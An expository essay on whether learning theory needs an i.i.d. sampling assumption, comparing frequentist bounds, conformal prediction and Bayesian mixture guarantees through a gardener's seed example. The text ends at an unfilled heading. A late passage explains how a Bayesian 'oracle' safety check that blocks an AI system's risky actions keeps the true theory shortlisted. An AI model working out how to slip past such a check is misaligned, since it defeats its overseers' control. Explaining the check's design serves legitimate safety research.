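# Bayesian and frequentist learning: is a theory of sampling needed?

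## The two treatments of learning and three meanings of "sampling"

Frequentist and Bayesian statistics are the two main approaches to drawing conclusions from data. A frequentist interprets a probability as how often something would happen if a procedure were repeated many times. A Bayesian interprets it as a degree of belief, which an observer revises as observations come in. Each approach has its own theory of learning, which describes how to make predictions from past observations and when to trust them. Frequentist theories usually start by assuming that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Bayesian theories need not start with this assumption, and people often consider that an advantage. The size of the advantage depends partly on what "sampling" means, and the word has several meanings even in very small problems.

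### Twenty seeds

A gardener plants 20 seeds from a large sack, and 14 sprout. How likely is the next seed to sprout?

Frequentists and Bayesians would normally start from the same model here. Every seed sprouts with the same unknown probability θ, and the fate of one seed has no bearing on the fate of another. Any particular record of 14 sprouts and 6 failures then has probability

θ^14 × (1 − θ)^6

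This expression is called the likelihood when the data are fixed and θ varies. It gives the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis about θ, and it peaks at θ = 14/20 = 0.7.

The frequentist takes 0.7 as the estimate of θ, and so as the chance that the next seed will sprout. Another 20 seeds from the same sack would probably have given a different figure. The sampling distribution describes how a statistic (here, the share of seeds that sprout) would vary over repeated data sets produced in the same way. If θ were 0.7, the share would vary between batches of 20 with a standard deviation of about 0.10.

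To get a 95% confidence interval, one can go through the possible values of θ and rule out those that make the result too surprising. If θ were 0.457, 14 or more seeds would sprout only 2.5% of the time. If θ were 0.881, 14 or fewer would sprout only 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from 0.46 to 0.88. The 95% refers to coverage, which is the share of repeated data sets in which the interval contains the true value. A confidence interval comes from a procedure built to have a stated coverage, and this procedure has coverage of at least 95% whatever the value of θ. Wasserman (2019), in *Intermediate Statistics*, a set of university lecture notes, imagines many people across the world each constructing such an interval, with 95% of the intervals containing the true value. The guarantee applies to the procedure and gives no probability that θ lies between 0.46 and 0.88.

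The Bayesian also needs a prior, the probabilities one gives to the hypotheses before taking the data into account. Suppose the gardener knows nothing about these seeds and spreads the prior evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so the total is one, gives the posterior, the probabilities after taking the data into account. To predict the next seed, the Bayesian averages θ over the posterior, which gives 15/22, or about 0.68. A 95% credible interval holds 95% of the posterior probability, and here it runs from 0.48 to 0.85. For these 20 seeds, θ does lie in this interval with probability 95%. But as Jeon and Van Roy (2024) observe of credible intervals generally in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, the probability is subjective because it rests on the prior.

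The difference between 0.70 and 0.68 is too small to change a gardener's plans. Frequentists can also get 15/22 by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. They call this Laplace smoothing, and Wasserman points out that it gives exactly the mean of a Bayesian posterior. So the two schools can calculate the same number and still disagree about what it means. Both also made the same assumption when they used a likelihood that multiplies one factor per seed.

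### Independent, identically distributed, exchangeable

Observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each is a separate draw from the same distribution, as with rolls of a single die. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, consider a large collection of handwritten digits from many different people close enough to i.i.d. for the assumption to be safe. Their example of data that violate the assumption is chemical compounds with known medical uses. Testing a compound is expensive, so chemists choose carefully which ones to test, and the tested compounds do not represent compounds in general. The assumption also fails for a die that wears down as one rolls it, because the distribution drifts even though the rolls may be independent.

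Observations are exchangeable when reordering them does not change their joint probability. All i.i.d. observations are exchangeable, but some exchangeable observations are not independent. For example, suppose two balls are drawn without replacement from an urn with three red balls and two black ones. The probability of red then black is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10, and the probability of black then red is 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/10, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because the second ball is red with probability 3/5 if the first is unknown, but 1/2 if the first was red.

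Daily temperatures are not exchangeable, because shuffling a year's record so that January days fall among July days produces a far less probable year. Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022) point out more generally in *Six Statistical Senses* that tomorrow is never strictly exchangeable with today, if only because time does not run backwards. When statisticians treat the future as exchangeable with the past, they usually mean only that whatever they cannot predict from known characteristics will vary as it did before.

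The gardener's seeds show why Bayesians care about exchangeability, the weaker notion. With the even prior, each seed has probability 1/2 of sprouting before the gardener has planted any. Once one seed sprouts, the probability for the next rises to 2/3. So for the Bayesian the seeds are exchangeable but not independent, and this dependence makes learning possible. Under strict independence, as Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang (2026) note in *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough*, the past would hold no information about the future. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) derives that, if a sprout is scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the covariance between any two outcomes equals the variance of the unknown probability θ, which for the even prior is 1/12. For an observer who already knew θ, that variance would be zero and there would be nothing to learn from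 the seeds.

The frequentist can call the same seeds independent and still learn from them, because θ is treated as a fixed number and the seeds are independent at that number, whatever it is. The Bayesian agrees that they are independent given θ, but is uncertain about θ, and that uncertainty makes the seeds dependent in the Bayesian's probabilities. A theorem by the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti connects the two descriptions in general.

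### Three things called sampling

Whether learning needs a theory of sampling is hard to discuss while the word covers three different things.

One meaning of "sampling" is the i.i.d. assumption itself, which concerns how the data come about. People make this assumption about data that nobody sampled in the ordinary sense. For example, they can treat the digits as i.i.d. even if no one chose the writers at random.

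Sampling can also mean judging a method over data sets that might have been drawn. Coverage is an example, since it counts successes over batches of seeds that the gardener never planted. The statistician Michael Jordan shows how odd this can seem in lecture slides for a Berkeley course (Jordan, in *Data, Inference, and Decisions*). Someone measures the heights of 100 randomly chosen people and takes the average, which is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it would be right on average over repeated samples. They then learn that the measuring device was faulty and would have recorded anyone over 7 feet as exactly 7 feet. Nobody in the sample was over 6.5 feet, so the fault affected none of the measurements. Yet the average is no longer unbiased, because the fault would have affected some of the samples that might have been drawn. A Bayesian who conditions on the 100 heights has no reason to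 change their conclusions. The fault doesn't change the probability of those readings for any possible value of the true mean, so the likelihood and the posterior stay the same.

Judging over possible data also requires deciding what counts as a repetition. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, stresses this for experiments that adapt as they go. A repetition could rerun the whole design, including the stopping rule, or hold part of what happened fixed. The question arises even in the seed example, because a gardener who planned to plant 20 seeds and one who planned to stop at the sixth failure could end up with identical records, but the other records they could have had are different.

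The last meaning is the physical random selection of units. For example, someone numbers the seeds in a sack and uses a random number generator to pick 20 of them. Because this is a physical act, one can check whether anybody performed it. It often goes wrong in practice, even when the pollster or the gardener does everything right. Craiu and colleagues remark that people in surveys before the 2016 US presidential election did not toss a fair coin to decide whether to respond. Random selection also does not automatically produce i.i.d. data. When someone picks 20 seeds from a packet of 50, the draws are exchangeable but not independent, as in the urn example.

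A learner can need one of these without needing another. The Bayesian gardener relied on independence given θ but considered only the batch in the ground. A pollster who draws names by lot can treat each person's opinion as fixed, so that all the probability comes from the lottery. That pollster needs random selection and judges the poll over the other samples the lottery might have picked, but need not assume that opinions are i.i.d. draws. A meteorologist who tests a forecasting method on a thousand simulated winters judges it over possible data, even though the days within each winter depend heavily on one another.

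### The claim and the reply

LessWrong's *Distributional Shifts*, a reference page on a forum about reasoning and AI, gives a short version of the claim that frequentist theory needs i.i.d. data and Bayesian learning does not. It says that many mathematical treatments of learning, "especially in the Frequentist camp", assume i.i.d. data, which sometimes lets theorists prove that a method will do well on new cases. Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian learner that considers every computable hypothesis, makes no such assumption. The point about mathematical treatments is fair, and the mathematical paper *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) also describes i.i.d. data as the standard assumption in machine learning.

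The usual reply is that both sides rely on the assumption in practice. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and the Bayesian models people do run mostly look like the gardener's, with one likelihood factor per observation. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) grounds the standard Bayesian treatment of i.i.d. data in a judgment that the observations are exchangeable. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), which gives a Bayesian account of how a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, also takes the examples within a task to be exchangeable. This doesn't refute the claim about what Bayesian learning requires in principle, but it makes the advantage look smaller for anyone choosing between methods. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt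 challenges the claim from the frequentist side, listing the frequentist's supposed dependence on i.i.d. data as a myth.

The strength of Steinhardt's objection depends partly on who counts as a frequentist. Here the word covers methods judged by their performance over possible data, including statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to examples will work on new ones. Steinhardt uses the word more broadly, for everything that is not Bayesian. Others distinguish the two schools by how they treat the parameter θ. In the University of Bath's *Schools of thought for statistical inference*, classical statisticians treat it as a fixed constant, and Bayesians give it a probability distribution. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Comments on Wasserman's "what is Bayesian/frequentist inference?"* (2012), objects to summing up the frequentist's aim as procedures with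 good long-run properties. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026), hardly sees the two as rivals, since Bayesian statistics produces inferences and frequentist statistics evaluates them. On Gelman's view, one can compute the gardener's credible interval and then ask about its coverage.

Gelman's distinction also shows a weakness in the usual claim, which compares a Bayesian calculation with a frequentist guarantee. The gardener can divide 14 by 20, or apply Bayes' rule, whatever the seeds are like. Independence matters when someone wants to guarantee that 0.7 will be about right for the seeds still in the sack. Similarly, Lu points out that Bayesian forecasts can be consistent with one another without any assumption of independence or exchangeability, but a guarantee about how often they will come true needs further assumptions about the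 process that produces the outcomes.

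## Where frequentist learning theory uses the i.i.d. assumption

Statistical learning theory is meant to provide the kind of guarantee that the gardener lacks for the seeds still in the sack. It usually deals with prediction rules instead of a single unknown number like θ. Suppose the gardener records each seed's weight, colour and age, and wants to predict from these whether it will sprout. They have 1,000 candidate rules, or hypotheses, and pick the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the seeds already planted. How well will that rule do on the rest of the sack?

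### A bound for a finite list of rules

A rule's training error is the share of planted seeds it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new seed wrong. The gardener can only see the training error, so the theory has to show that the two are close.

Start with a single rule that the gardener chose before seeing any data. Hoeffding's inequality states that, with n independent seeds, the training error differs from the true error by ε or more with probability at most

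2 × exp(−2nε²)

The proof shows where independence comes in. For any positive number λ, take the exponential of λ times the number of mistakes in excess of what one would expect. Because the seeds are independent, the average value of this exponential is a product of n factors, one per seed, and each factor is at most exp(λ²/8). If the training error exceeds the true error by ε or more, the exponential is at least exp(λnε), and the probability of that is at most

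exp(−λnε) × exp(nλ²/8)

Setting λ = 4ε minimizes this, giving exp(−2nε²). The factor of 2 in the inequality covers errors in the other direction. For ε = 0.1, 185 seeds bring the probability down to 5%.

But the gardener didn't choose the rule in advance. If each of 1,000 rules has a 5% chance of a misleading training error, one should expect up to 50 misleading ones, and picking the rule with the fewest mistakes favours those that look too good. The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any rule on a list of |H| rules misleads by ε or more is at most 2|H| × exp(−2nε²). To keep this below δ, the gardener needs

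n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

With 1,000 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is 530. With probability at least 95%, every rule on the list then has a training error within 0.1 of its true error, including whichever one the gardener picks. The chosen rule's true error is then at most 0.2 above that of the best rule on the list. The number of seeds needed grows slowly with the length of the list, and a million rules would need only 876.

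The result holds for any distribution, including one in which the same kind of seed sometimes sprouts and sometimes fails. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf contrast this with ordinary statistics, which usually assumes that the distribution belongs to some known family. The guarantee here depends entirely on how the gardener's seeds are sampled.

### What happens when the assumption fails

The union bound holds for any events, even dependent ones, so the i.i.d. assumption is used only in Hoeffding's inequality and the conclusions drawn from it. The average over many seeds tends to be close to its expected value because the seeds are independent, and that expected value equals the error rate on the next seed because they are identically distributed.

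Suppose a spreadsheet fault has copied each of 53 seeds ten times, giving the gardener 530 records that are not independent. Each record, taken alone, still comes from the right distribution, but the training error over the 530 records is exactly the training error over the 53 seeds. The formula gives an ε of about 0.32 with n = 53, but a gardener who used n = 530 would claim 0.1. Milder dependence is common. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention time series, where people often cut training examples from overlapping stretches of the same record.

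Observations can be independent even when their source drifts. Suppose a spam filter's error rate climbs steadily from 0 to 20% over 530 emails as spammers adapt. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, because it allows independent observations to have different distributions, and the measured error will probably be near 10%, the average over the period. But the inequality doesn't limit tomorrow's error rate, which will be 20% if the spammers stop adapting and higher if they continue.

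The second failure seems to me more serious in principle, because more data can often fix dependence. Using ten times as many seeds would fix the problem in the spreadsheet, but adding more old emails would only help us estimate the old average more precisely.

### Infinitely many rules

The formula is useless for an infinite list, and even very simple lists can be infinite. One example is the list of threshold functions, which contains the rule "predict a sprout if the seed weighs more than t milligrams" for every number t.

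The data can't distinguish most of the thresholds in the infinite list from one another. If the gardener lines up n seeds of different weights in order, thresholds that fall in the same gap label every seed the same way, so there are only n + 1 possible labellings. The proof for infinite lists uses this fact by imagining a second batch of n seeds from the same source, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf call a ghost sample. If every rule has similar error rates on both batches, its training error is also close to its true error. Only the labels on these 2n seeds now matter, so the number of ways the rules can label them replaces |H|, though with worse constants. For two batches of 530 seeds, the infinite list of thresholds gives 1,061 labellings. The proof uses the i.i.d. assumption again here, because the imaginary batch must come from the same distribution as the real one.

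The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how fast the number of labellings can grow. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They can give a single seed either label, but when two seeds differ in weight, no threshold predicts that the lighter one will sprout and the heavier one will fail.

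If the VC dimension is a finite number d, the number of ways the rules can label n points grows no faster than a polynomial, roughly n to the power d. The exponential in the bound eventually shrinks faster than this polynomial grows, so the bound tends to zero as n increases. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for every n there are n points that the rules can label in all 2^n ways. The list of all conceivable rules has infinite VC dimension. For any results from the planted seeds and any predictions about the others, some rule on the list matches both.

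*On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (Dawid and Tewari, 2022) states that, for yes-or-no predictions with i.i.d. data, a class of rules is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that some method's expected true error approaches that of the best rule in the class as n grows, at a rate that holds for every distribution. When a class is learnable, picking the rule with the lowest training error is enough to learn it. This theorem is specific to i.i.d. data, and threshold rules are no longer learnable when the sequence can be arbitrary.

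### Dependence that fades

The usual way to relax independence is a mixing condition, which requires observations far apart in time to be almost independent. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) uses a common form called β-mixing. Suppose a series is cut in two and τ observations are removed at the cut. β-mixing compares this series with a version in which the second part is replaced by an independent copy. The coefficient β(τ) is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two versions, over all places to cut. For i.i.d. data it is zero even when τ = 0.

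Suppose a machine produces 530 daily readings, and readings ten days apart are nearly independent. Keeping every tenth reading leaves 53 that can be treated almost as i.i.d. draws, much like the example of the gardener with the copied seeds. Dawid and Tewari note that learning theory under mixing largely resembles the i.i.d. theory for this reason, and that some Markov processes, in which the future depends on the past only through the present state, satisfy such conditions. This line of work relaxes independence but still assumes stationarity, meaning that the probabilities do not change over time, so it does not solve the problem of the drifting spam filter. The forecaster also has to know, or assume, how fast β(τ) falls.

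Exchangeability is a different way to weaken the i.i.d. assumption, and some exchangeable data never mix. Pestov (2010), in *Predictive PAC learnability*, gives the extreme example of a sequence that repeats one randomly drawn object forever. The sequence is exchangeable because reordering identical items changes nothing. But the learner sees only that one object, so no nontrivial class of rules is learnable in the usual sense.

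Pestov avoids the problem by changing the goal so that the learner only has to predict later members of the same sequence. Repeating the label it has already seen then works perfectly. Pestov proves, under a mild technical condition, that a finite VC dimension is enough for this goal on any infinite exchangeable sequence. Under this goal, the learner gives up knowledge of the wider population.

### Conformal prediction

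Conformal prediction also concerns the next observation, and its exact guarantee requires only exchangeability. Suppose the gardener has a model that predicts a seedling's height, fitted on some earlier plants. They test it on 19 more seedlings and record the size of each error as a score. A twentieth seedling is about to come up.

If the 20 seedlings are exchangeable, the largest of the 20 scores is equally likely to belong to any of them. The new score therefore exceeds all 19 past ones with probability at most 1/20 (ties can only lower this probability). If the largest past error was 3 cm and the model predicts 15 cm, the gardener reports an interval from 12 to 18 cm. This procedure has coverage of at least 95%, where coverage now means the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the new observation. The coverage holds whether the model is a neural network or a guess, but a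 bad model makes the interval wide.

With n past scores and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For 99 scores and 95% coverage, that is the 95th smallest. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) also describes the full method, which needs no separate data for fitting. For each possible height of the new seedling, this method refits the model with that height included and keeps the height if its score does not rank too high among all n + 1.

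The idea goes back to *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013), which first appeared in 1998. They assumed i.i.d. data, but their argument works by averaging over reorderings. They used support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on a few of the training examples, called support vectors. If 5% of the examples are support vectors, then by symmetry the newest example is one of them with probability 5%. On handwritten 2s and 7s from US mail, with 800 training and 100 test examples, their own prediction method made 5 errors and the ordinary support vector machine made 1. They ended up keeping the machine's predictions and using the symmetry argument only to attach a level of confidence, much as people use conformal prediction today.

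The main weakness of the guarantee is that it averages over all seedlings. If coverage is 97% for nine-tenths of seedlings and 77% for the rest, the average is still 95%, but a gardener with a seed from the smaller group would want to know that its coverage is only 77%. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that this cannot be fixed without further assumptions. If a method guarantees 95% coverage at every value of a continuous feature, such as weight, for every i.i.d. distribution, then its intervals for an unbounded outcome must have infinite expected length at every such value. This is because the gardener will almost surely never have seen a seed of exactly a given weight, so the distribution of outcomes at that weight could be anything without affecting the data.

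So full i.i.d. sampling does not guarantee coverage for each kind of seed either, but a stronger model can. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook prediction interval for linear regression has the right coverage at every predictor value if the relationship is linear and the noise is normal with constant variance.

### How much full i.i.d. sampling would add

Exchangeability is weaker than i.i.d., so one might expect that a method using the full i.i.d. assumption could do much better. The two assumptions can differ greatly for finite data sets. For example, a random ordering of the numbers 1 to 20 is exchangeable, but 20 independent draws from the same distribution would produce each number exactly once with a probability of at most about 1 in 43 million.

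This difference matters little for prediction. Tibshirani and colleagues show that any method with guaranteed coverage for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, reviews a 2003 result by Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman about methods that are valid only for i.i.d. data. When there are few possible labels, one can convert any such method into a conformal one with little loss of precision. The original result was hard to apply because it involved unspecified constants, which Vovk's version removes. The possible loss grows with the number of labels.

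For small data sets, the i.i.d. assumption can still give a noticeably tighter bound than exchangeability. Vovk (2025), in *Inductive randomness predictors*, works out a case that fits the gardener. Before looking at the 19 scores, she fixes a limit of 3 cm and asks how probable it is that all 19 stay below it and the twentieth exceeds it. If the data are only assumed to be exchangeable, this probability can be as high as 1/20, because exactly one of the 20 scores might exceed the limit, and that score is equally likely to be in any position. If the data are i.i.d., each score exceeds the limit with the same probability p, independently of the others, so the probability is p(1 − p)^19, which is at most about 0.019.

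If all 19 errors stay below 3 cm, a gardener who accepts the full i.i.d. assumption can rule out a larger error for the next seedling at a level of 1.9% instead of 5%. The improvement approaches a factor of e, about 2.72, as the number of scores grows. Vovk considers that substantial by the standards of statistics, but the method has a serious drawback, because the gardener must fix the width of the interval before seeing the 19 scores. I think the improvement is real but modest, given how hard the assumption is to check.

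### When the data are not exchangeable

Time series are not exchangeable, yet people apply conformal prediction to them and often get about the coverage they asked for. Barber and Pananjady explain why. In simulations with noise that carried over for t time steps, they found a shortfall in coverage that looked proportional to t/n. They then proved that, for a stationary series and a model fitted on separate data that uses only current features, coverage falls short of its target by at most the smallest value, over all gaps τ, of

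τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)

With 999 past scores and dependence that vanishes after ten steps, the shortfall is at most 10/1,000, so a 95% interval still has at least 94% coverage. An earlier bound by Oliveira and colleagues had a square root in place of τ/n, which would allow a shortfall on the order of 10 percentage points here. Barber and Pananjady constructed series for which the shortfall matches their bound up to a constant factor, so the bound can't be improved by more than that factor without further assumptions.

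*Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) proves that coverage for series of that kind approaches the stated level as the series grows. This is weaker than a guarantee for a series of a given length.

When the distribution drifts, guarantees need assumptions other than i.i.d. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage when past and new observations have different distributions. The bound uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of falling below any given value. It helps someone who has reason to think that tomorrow's distribution is close to the old ones, but the owner of the spam filter has no such reason. Another approach gives past observations unequal weights. A gardener who knows that the next sack holds twice the share of old seeds can give more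 weight to the old seeds already observed, but Barber and Pananjady point out that such knowledge is rarely available for time series.

Other data have some symmetry without being fully exchangeable. With pupils' test scores, for example, one may be willing to shuffle pupils within a school and to swap whole schools, but not to move single pupils between schools. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) builds on a method by Dobriban and Yu that uses such symmetries to get average coverage in layered data, networks and images. The newer paper aims for intervals that also adapt to the particular case.

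Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, find a common pattern in several of these methods. Each takes part of the information in the data as known and assumes a probability distribution for the rest. In the gardener's case, we take the 20 scores as known, but not their order, and assume every order is equally probable. With a known shift, some orders are more probable than others. Someone who gives up exchangeability therefore has to supply another distribution, and the coverage depends on how accurate that distribution is. The exception is a family of methods that treat forecasting as a game against nature and assume no distribution.

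## How a Bayesian learner predicts without an i.i.d. assumption

Bayesians who give up exchangeability also need another distribution to replace it, but they don't have to choose just one. They can assign weights to many hypotheses, including some in which the data drift or depend on the past, and update those weights as they observe more data.

### Hypotheses about whole sequences

In the gardener's model the likelihood had one factor per seed, but Bayes' rule works for any hypothesis that gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations. One can specify such a hypothesis by giving the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence. A hypothesis can therefore describe a steady trend, a seven-year cycle or a process with a long memory.

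Suppose the gardener records whether each day is wet or dry and considers two hypotheses. Under the i.i.d. hypothesis, every day is wet with probability 1/2, whatever came before. Under the memory hypothesis, the first day is wet with probability 1/2, and each later day has the same weather as the day before with probability 0.8. Each hypothesis has a prior of 1/2. Three wet days come, followed by three dry ones. The i.i.d. hypothesis gives this record a probability of

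(1/2)^6 ≈ 0.0156

and the memory hypothesis gives it

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0410

The priors are equal, so the posterior of the memory hypothesis is 0.0410 divided by the sum of the two numbers, or about 0.72. To forecast the seventh day, the gardener averages the two hypotheses' probabilities of a dry day, 0.8 and 0.5, weighted by their posteriors, which also gives about 0.72.

The order of the days matters. If wet and dry days had alternated, the record would still contain three of each, but its probability under the memory hypothesis would be only 0.00016, and the posterior probability of that hypothesis would fall to 1%. A learner with an exchangeable prior would have assigned both records the same probability.

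The owner of the drifting spam filter can use the same method by including a hypothesis on which the error rate rises by the same amount with each email. If the rate really did rise from 0 to 20% over 530 emails, the recorded errors would typically be thousands of times more probable under this hypothesis than under a constant rate of 10%. The owner would then expect an error rate of about 20% on the next email, whereas averaging the past errors would give 10%.

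But suppose the list also contains a hypothesis on which the rate climbs in the same way and then levels off after email 530. Both climbing hypotheses give the record exactly the same probability, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities is the same as the ratio of their priors. For the thousandth email, the hypothesis that keeps climbing implies an error rate of 38% and the one that levels off implies 20%, and their relative weight in the prediction depends only on the prior.

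### The ln(1/w) bound

Bayesians can prove a guarantee for this kind of learner if the true process, the one that generates the data, is among the hypotheses. Call its prior weight w. The learner's own probability for a sequence is the average of the probabilities under all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. This average is called the mixture, and its forecasts are the ones that updating by Bayes' rule produces. No term in the average is negative, so dropping every term except the true process's leaves

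mixture probability ≥ w × true probability

for every sequence. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives most of the theory from this one inequality. Rearranging it and taking logarithms gives

ln(true probability / mixture probability) ≤ ln(1/w)

Averaging the left-hand side over the sequences that the true process might produce gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when they are the same. Both probabilities are products of one-step forecasts, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per step. The divergence for the whole sequence is therefore the sum of the expected errors of the single forecasts, and this sum is at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is.

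For w = 1/1000 the limit is 6.9 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms). A forecast of 50% when the true probability is 80% adds 0.19 nats to the sum, so the learner can expect to make at most about 36 errors of that size or larger in total. The forecasts also converge to the true probabilities, because a sum of infinitely many positive terms can be finite only if the terms shrink towards zero. Hutter's proof does not assume that the data are i.i.d., Markov or stationary.

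The bound is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, for a thousand equally weighted hypotheses, and only twice that, 13.8 nats, for a million. The union bound for the gardener's list of rules also depended on the logarithm of the list's length. Unlike that bound, which held even if every rule on the list was bad, this one requires the true hypothesis to be on the list.

Hutter also bounds the loss of a Bayesian who acts on the forecasts and loses between 0 and 1 for each mistake. The square root of the Bayesian's total expected loss exceeds that of someone who knows the true process by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), which is 3.7 for w = 1/1000. If the informed person's expected loss is 10,000, the Bayesian's is at most about 10,760.

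These results depend on averaging over the hypotheses. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) compare the mixture with a learner who forecasts from the single most probable hypothesis, measuring error with a close relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound for the mixture is again ln(1/w), but for the single hypothesis it is 21/w, or 21,000 when w is 1/1000. They note that the actual error is much smaller in many important cases, though one can construct examples in which it is that large.

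When the hypotheses form a continuum, like the gardener's values of θ, no single one has positive weight. The bound then grows with the number of observations n, roughly as (d/2) ln n for d unknown parameters. With the even prior and a true θ of 0.7, Hutter's formula gives a total expected error of about 3.3 nats after 1,000 seeds and 6.8 after a million.

A limit on the total error does not determine when the errors will occur. The two climbing hypotheses for the spam filter give the same forecasts for 530 emails, so an owner who favours the wrong one makes the extra errors only after that. Hutter points out that, after a fixed number of observations, the total bound guarantees nothing about the next one. If all the hypotheses are i.i.d., however, Hutter reports that the expected error at the nth observation is at most a constant times ln(1/w)/n. The i.i.d. assumption therefore gives the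 Bayesian a guarantee about the next observation based on the number of past ones. Statistical learning theory uses the assumption for much the same purpose.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a convergence theorem in 1962. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses it to show that a mixture's forecasts converge, with probability one, to those of whichever process on its list generates the data. The theorem requires only that the learner gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process. It also applies to two Bayesians with different priors, a case philosophers call merging of opinions. *Bayesian learning* (de Heide, 2021) explains that the particular prior matters little as long as people agree on what is possible. However, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so merging could take more time than anyone has.

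### Good forecasts without finding the truth

Forecasts can converge even if the learner never finds out which hypothesis is true. This matters in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), where Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want to build a safety check that blocks an AI system's action when the probability of harm might be too high. Hypotheses that fit the data equally well may give different probabilities of harm, so the check has to keep track of which hypotheses remain credible.

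With i.i.d. data, the posterior of the true theory tends to 1 with probability one, provided that the list of theories is countable, no two are identical and the true one has a positive prior. Each new observation adds, on average, the same amount of evidence for the true theory against a given rival, so the evidence grows without limit.

Without i.i.d. data, later observations can stop providing evidence about which theory is true. Bengio and colleagues construct an example with two theories that disagree only about the first observation. Suppose the true theory gives a 1 a probability of 5%, the rival gives it 100%, and both treat everything afterwards as tosses of a fair coin. If the first observation is a 1, the weight of the true theory drops from 1/2 to 0.048 and stays there forever, because both theories assign the same probabilities to all later observations. The learner still predicts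 those observations with exactly the right probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues can still prove a weaker bound, which limits how far the truth's weight can fall. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. After each observation, Bayes' rule gives

new W = W × (mixture's probability of the observation) / (true probability of the observation)

The expected new value of W is the average of its values after each possible observation, weighted by the observations' true probabilities. These probabilities cancel, leaving the current W times a sum of the mixture's probabilities. That sum is at most 1, so W never rises on average.

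Ville's inequality limits the probability that a positive quantity with this property ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value to at most δ. A gambler in a fair game, for instance, has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at that point and profit on average, so the game would not be fair. The inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. For a prior of 1/1000 and δ = 0.05, this lower bound is 1/20,000. The bound is nearly as tight as possible. If the true theory in the example had started with a prior of 1%, its weight would have dropped to 0.000505, just above the bound of 0.0005.

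The safety check uses this floor. It ranks the theories by posterior and shortlists each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the shortlist at all times. The highest probability of harm that any shortlisted theory assigns is then at least as high as the true probability. However, nobody knows the prior of the true theory. A cautious guess makes α tiny, so the shortlist may include improbable theories that predict harm, and the check may then block harmless actions.

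### When the true process is missing

All these guarantees assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that the learner's hypotheses include the process that generates the data. Legg and colleagues remark that Sherlock Holmes always works in the realizable case, because one of the people involved must be the culprit.

Bengio and colleagues show that if all of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses are false, it may never settle on one, even with i.i.d. data. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 80% of the time and that it lands heads 20% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 10,000 tosses, a gap of 100 between the numbers of heads and tails would be ordinary, and the learner would then be practically certain of a false hypothesis, with odds of 4^100 to 1. Because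 the gap returns to zero and changes sign infinitely often, the learner keeps switching between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

A frequentist choosing between the rules "always predict heads" and "always predict tails" would predict this coin no better than the Bayesian does. But the frequentist would see from the training errors, which would be near 50% for both rules, that neither rule predicts well. The Bayesian can't learn this from the posterior, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other.

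Part of the guarantee still holds, because the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that a hypothesis on the list gives it, where w is that hypothesis's prior, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Sterkenburg uses this to compare predictors by log loss, which is ln(1/p) when a predictor gave probability p to what happened. On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most ln(1/w). Daniil Ryabko's theorems extend this kind of comparison to much larger classes of processes. For the fair coin, though, this bound only means that the learner does almost as well as two poor hypotheses.

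### Solomonoff induction

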